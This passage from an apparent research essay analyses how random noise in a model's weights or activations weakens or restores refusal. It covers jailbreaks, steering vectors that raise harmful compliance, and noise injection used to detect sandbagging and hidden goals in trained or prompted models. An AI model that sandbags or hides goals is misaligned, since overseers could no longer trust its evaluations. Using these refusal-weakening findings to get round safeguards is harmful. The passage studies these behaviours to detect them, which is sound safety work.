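Suppose that extra training raises μ and leaves τ and the noise unchanged. The noise then multiplies the number inside Q by the same factor in the original and retrained models. In the original model, the number falls from 1.11 to 0.48, so the factor is 0.43. In the retrained model, it should fall from 1.45 to 0.63, which corresponds to 26.5% non-refusals.

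Under the damage reading, noise destroys a fixed share of refusals, however firm they are. That share is 21% based on the original figures, so the prediction for the retrained model is 26.8%.

| Measure, after extra training and with noise at 0.10 | Threshold prediction | Damage prediction | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 26.5% | 26.8% | 26.4% |
| Harmful, by HarmBench's classifier | 21.5% | 22.3% | 21.1% |
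| Unsafe, by Llama Guard | 35.6% | 35.5% | 26.0% |

Both predictions fit two of the measures well and miss the third by the same amount. Average refusal rates like these are not enough to distinguish between the interpretations, even though the threshold formula fits them closely.

Liu and colleagues also tried a short second stage of training that scored the model under small random changes to its weights. Non-refusals at a noise level of 0.10 fell from 26.4% to 23.3%, while the rate without noise stayed about the same, at 7.7%. In the threshold model, this stage seems to have made the refusal signal less sensitive to noise without moving it further from the threshold. The improvement is small, but it suggests that sensitivity to noise depends partly on training.

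Work on random changes to weights adds a little more. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024) moved models' weights in random directions and measured safety along the way. This work introduced the term "safety basin" for a region around the original weights where safety holds up. *AsFT* (2025) gives a formal definition. If θ stands for the weights, *d₁* and *d₂* for two random directions, and *S* for the rate of harmful compliance, the basin consists of the steps *x* and *y*, up to some maximum size, for which

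S(θ + x·d₁ + y·d₂) ≤ a chosen limit

We would expect a basin if most plain harmful requests were well above a threshold. In the earlier worked example, a request with a signal of 1.5 is refused 99.4% of the time at σ = 0.2, but only 89% of the time at σ = 0.4. The basin is also compatible with the damage reading, because many robust systems tolerate small disturbances and fail under larger ones.

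### How to tell the two explanations apart

Results for individual requests would be more informative than averages. If the model refuses when a signal exceeds a threshold, noise should remove the refusals closest to the threshold first. With a threshold of 1 and σ = 0.4, a request with a signal of 1.2 would lose its refusal in 31% of runs, and one with a signal of 1.8 in only 2%. If noise instead removed a fixed share of refusals, both requests would lose theirs equally often.

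Researchers could rank requests without looking at activations by running each one many times and counting refusals, as Larsen did. A request that the model refuses in 18 of 20 runs is presumably closer to the threshold than one it refuses every time. This test is not decisive, because a behaviour that is easily disrupted might also be easiest to disrupt in borderline cases.

The threshold reading also predicts that noise will make the model refuse more often when given the harmful requests that already lie below the threshold. General damage gives no obvious reason for a compliant reply to turn into a proper refusal. *Can typos cause harm* reports that, in several open models, small changes to the wording of harmful queries that kept their meaning sometimes turned unsafe responses into safe refusals, which the paper describes as "bidirectional instability". This fits a threshold, but Larsen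 found that some replies also change between repeated runs of the same prompt, so an experiment would have to subtract that background rate first.

*The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction raised harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. Under the threshold formula, these rates would place the requests between 1.1 and 2.3 noise widths above the threshold. A sharper test of how a random vector breaks a refusal is to reverse the vector's sign. If the original vector works by lowering the refusal signal, the reversed one should raise the signal and leave the refusal intact. If the original works by damaging the model, the reversed one should often break the refusal too. This test doesn't require knowing the refusal direction.

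Someone who knows the refusal direction could remove the part of each noise draw that lies along it. If the threshold reading is right, the remaining noise should do much less harm. Li and colleagues ran this kind of test on vectors for personality traits and found that the effects shrank. Such vectors can raise harmful compliance far more than the random ones in *The Rogue Scalpel*. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, steering towards "self-awareness" raised it from 4% to 42% without any jailbreak. The trait results show that large movements along the refusal direction matter, but they don't settle whether random noise works the same way, because so little of it lies along that direction.

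### Noise and deliberate underperformance

When a model refuses, it withholds an answer that it could give. A model can also hide an ability by deliberately underperforming on a test, which is called sandbagging. This worries AI developers because a model that scored badly on purpose could appear safer than it is.

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed using noise to detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. They took models that they had told or trained to underperform, added noise to the weights in increasing steps, and tracked the test scores. Noise usually lowers a normal model's score, so if the score rises instead, the model may have been sandbagging.

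*Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities*, a student project, reproduced the main effect on a different model and test. The student gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the first 350 questions from a set of school mathematics problems, under either a normal prompt or one that told it to be much less capable than usual. The experiment used five noise levels and ten random seeds, each of which fixes one pattern of noise. The underperforming model recovered its true ability with some seeds but not others.

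The model most often underperformed by skipping its reasoning and guessing, so that its reply began directly with "ANSWER:". Among the underperforming runs, accuracy was strongly correlated with how rarely this happened. Noise seems to have restored accuracy by making the model work step by step again.

Sometimes a small amount of one noise pattern lowered the score, while a larger amount of the same pattern raised it. This does not fit a simple threshold, under which a pattern that pushes towards recovery at full strength should push the same way, but more weakly, at half strength. Lin and colleagues found similar irregularity when they scanned jailbroken prompts. However, the student project's author was not completely certain that the code had reused the same pattern at each noise level.

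Only some seeds work, so a tester would try several and look at the best score. But even if ten runs differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would beat the mean by about 4.6 points on average. A tester should therefore select the best run in the same way for a normal model, and treat only the difference between the two models' results as evidence of sandbagging.

Models trained to underperform are a harder test than models told to do so in the prompt. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team trained some models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify them. The researchers reproduced the effect of noise on models told to underperform, but they applied noise to the password-locked models only after the contest, when they knew which ones were underperforming. They reasonably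 consider the technique promising, but nobody has yet tested it blind.

### Mixed results from fuzzing

Researchers call the use of noise to bring out hidden behaviour "fuzzing", after a method of testing software with many varied inputs. Experiments that added random vectors to a model's activations produced very uneven results. Most used Qwen2.5-7B and added the vector at layer 7 of 28. The last two rows concern a separate, password-locked model.

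| What the model withheld | Effect of random noise |
|---|---|
| That it had followed a hint to choose its answer to a maths question | It mentioned the hint more often |
| The truth about Santa Claus, when the user claimed to be four | It called Santa fictional more often |
| Correct arithmetic without written steps, after an instruction to make mistakes | Large improvement |
| Correct arithmetic with written steps, after the same instruction | Moderate improvement |
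| Solutions to harder maths problems, with greedy decoding | No improvement |
| The same solutions, sampled at a temperature of 1 | Small improvement from the best of 100 random vectors |

As a control, the hint experiment included prompts with no hint. The noisy model never mentioned a hint in these cases, which suggests that its mentions elsewhere reflected the prompt rather than random output. The improvement was moderate when the model wrote out its steps because it tended to reason properly despite being told to make mistakes, leaving less hidden ability for noise to recover.

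The password-locked model is the most discouraging case. Researchers also tried training it on the rare correct answers it gave under noise, but this never really helped. A vector found by optimisation did recover some of the ability, raising the score of a password-locked version of DeepSeek-Math-7B on a standard mathematics test from 3% to 23%. This agrees with the earlier theorem that a well-chosen constant push does at least as well as random variation.

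One fuzzing experiment came close to testing refusal. It gave Qwen a harmful question and measured how often the model gave real help. The result was inconclusive because the model already helped quite often without noise.

Noise also did little to make a model reveal a hidden goal. Researchers had trained the model to pursue the goal and to avoid revealing it under questioning. Without noise, it disclosed the goal in about 0.1% to 0.2% of its replies. The best noise level raised this to about 0.7%.

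The increase from 0.15% to 0.7% is roughly fivefold, but a little noise can multiply the rate of a rare event. Under the threshold formula, these rates correspond to distances of 2.97 and 2.46 noise widths. Added noise about two thirds as strong as the randomness already in the model's replies would produce this change, but it would raise a rate of 30% only to about 33%.

### Refusal as the suppressor or the thing suppressed

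Random noise contains no information about arithmetic or secret goals, so when it improves a score, the model must already have had the ability, and something must have kept it out of the reply. The noise could have tipped a close decision between reasoning and guessing, which would resemble stochastic resonance. It could also have weakened the effect of the instruction to do badly, which would resemble the mixed account of jailbreaks.

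The evidence from weight noise favours the second explanation. Each seed's noise pattern stays the same for all 350 questions, so it acts as a fixed change to the model rather than as fresh noise. With some seeds the model also recovers its true ability, which looks more like the removal of an instruction than a series of lucky crossings, since those would happen on only some questions.

Refusal can play either part in this arrangement:

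| Situation | What the model withholds | What holds it back | Typical effect of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Harmful help | Refusal | Refusal falls |
| Jailbroken request | Refusal | The jailbreak | Refusal often returns, depending on the attack |
| Instruction to underperform | A correct answer | The instruction | Scores sometimes rise |
| Password-locked model | A correct answer | Training | Little or no gain from activation noise |

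Noise can both remove and restore refusal without any special connection to recognition of harm. It can disrupt refusal, which lets the model comply, or disrupt the jailbreak, which lets the model refuse. The outcome depends on which is more easily disrupted. A defence based on noise therefore needs a level that disrupts the jailbreak but preserves refusal. In Llama-3-8B, noise at a relative level of 0.08 already raised the non-refusal rate on plain harmful requests by about ten percentage points, so the range of suitable levels may be narrow, at least for noise added to the activations.

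The table also suggests that noise undoes instructions in a prompt more easily than habits from training. This is uncertain because the experiments used different models, tasks and kinds of noise. One proposed explanation compares noise to alcohol, which impairs a person's planning more than their reflexes. A model that works out step by step how to keep a secret might slip up under noise, while one trained to avoid a topic automatically would not. Shahani and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly, since noise weakened refusal but left step-by-step reasoning largely intact.

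### Whether models notice the noise

Noise might also restore refusal by causing the model to detect an abnormal input and become more cautious. Neither the resonance account nor the fragility account includes this mechanism.

Language models can detect noise in their own activations. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight open models, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, two sentences, disturbed its activations during one of them, and asked which sentence had been disturbed. They used either normally distributed noise or dropout, which sets a random share of the activations to zero. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model reached about 80% accuracy or better (guessing would give 50%), and most reached 100%.

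To check that noise was not simply drawing the models towards the disturbed sentence, the researchers again disturbed one of two sentences but asked an ordinary question, such as which sentence was about animals. Within a range of noise levels, the models answered more than 95% of these questions correctly and could still locate the disturbance. For most models, the researchers also ruled out the possibility that disturbed sentences merely seemed less probable as text.

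The results varied more when the models saw only one sentence and had to say whether anything had disturbed it. Without a disturbance, no model answered "Yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest noise level, most answered "Yes" at least 95.9% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma4-31B and Olmo3.1-32B did less well. Olmo rarely answered "Yes", although it could tell which of two sentences was disturbed.

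Olmo's developers have published versions of the model from each stage of training, so the researchers could trace where this reluctance came from. The earliest version, before any later training, could already locate disturbances better than chance. A later stage trained the model on preferred and rejected replies. This made it answer "No" more often to any question without a clear answer, but did not make it less sensitive to noise. Later training can thus change how a model answers questions about a disturbance without changing its ability to detect one. Safety training could in principle work similarly, teaching a model to refuse when its input seems abnormal.

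Two results are relevant to the jailbreak experiments. Most models located the disturbance with 90% accuracy even when the sentence was three tokens long, so a small disturbance in a prompt may be detectable. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them, which fits the idea that later layers amplify early noise.

Noise levels are difficult to compare across models. Mistral-Small-24B could answer simple questions reliably only with noise up to a standard deviation of 0.004, whereas Seed-OSS-36B could do so up to 0.27, nearly 70 times as much. The same noise level could therefore have no effect on Seed-OSS-36B but make Mistral-Small-24B produce gibberish.

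Fornasiere and colleagues asked models a direct question with fixed answers to choose from, and did not test refusal. Their results do not show that a model would notice noise without being asked, or act on it. When the damage is visible in the text, as in Ji and colleagues' experiment, a model may say that it does not understand the question. This response is cautious, but it does not show that the model has recognised the harm.

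Other results are evidence against the idea that models generally refuse when something seems wrong. Lin and colleagues' disturbances rarely made models refuse ordinary requests, even after a search. Activation noise also made Llama-3-8B refuse plain harmful requests less often. However, the closely related Llama-3.1-8B was among the worst models at reporting disturbances, so a model that detects noise more reliably might behave differently.

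A narrower version of the idea is still possible. Signs of tampering and signs of harm might each be too weak to cause refusal alone but strong enough together. Noise would then restore refusal of jailbroken requests without affecting ordinary ones, which the resonance account also predicts.

To test whether the noise itself acts as a warning, researchers could put an unrelated, harmless sentence into a jailbroken prompt and add noise only to that sentence. This would leave the jailbreak's wording intact and would not directly affect how the model processes the harmful request. If refusal returned anyway, and returned more often in models that are good at detecting noise, the noise would probably be acting as a warning. Adding the same noise to a matched benign prompt would show whether it also makes the model refuse harmless requests.
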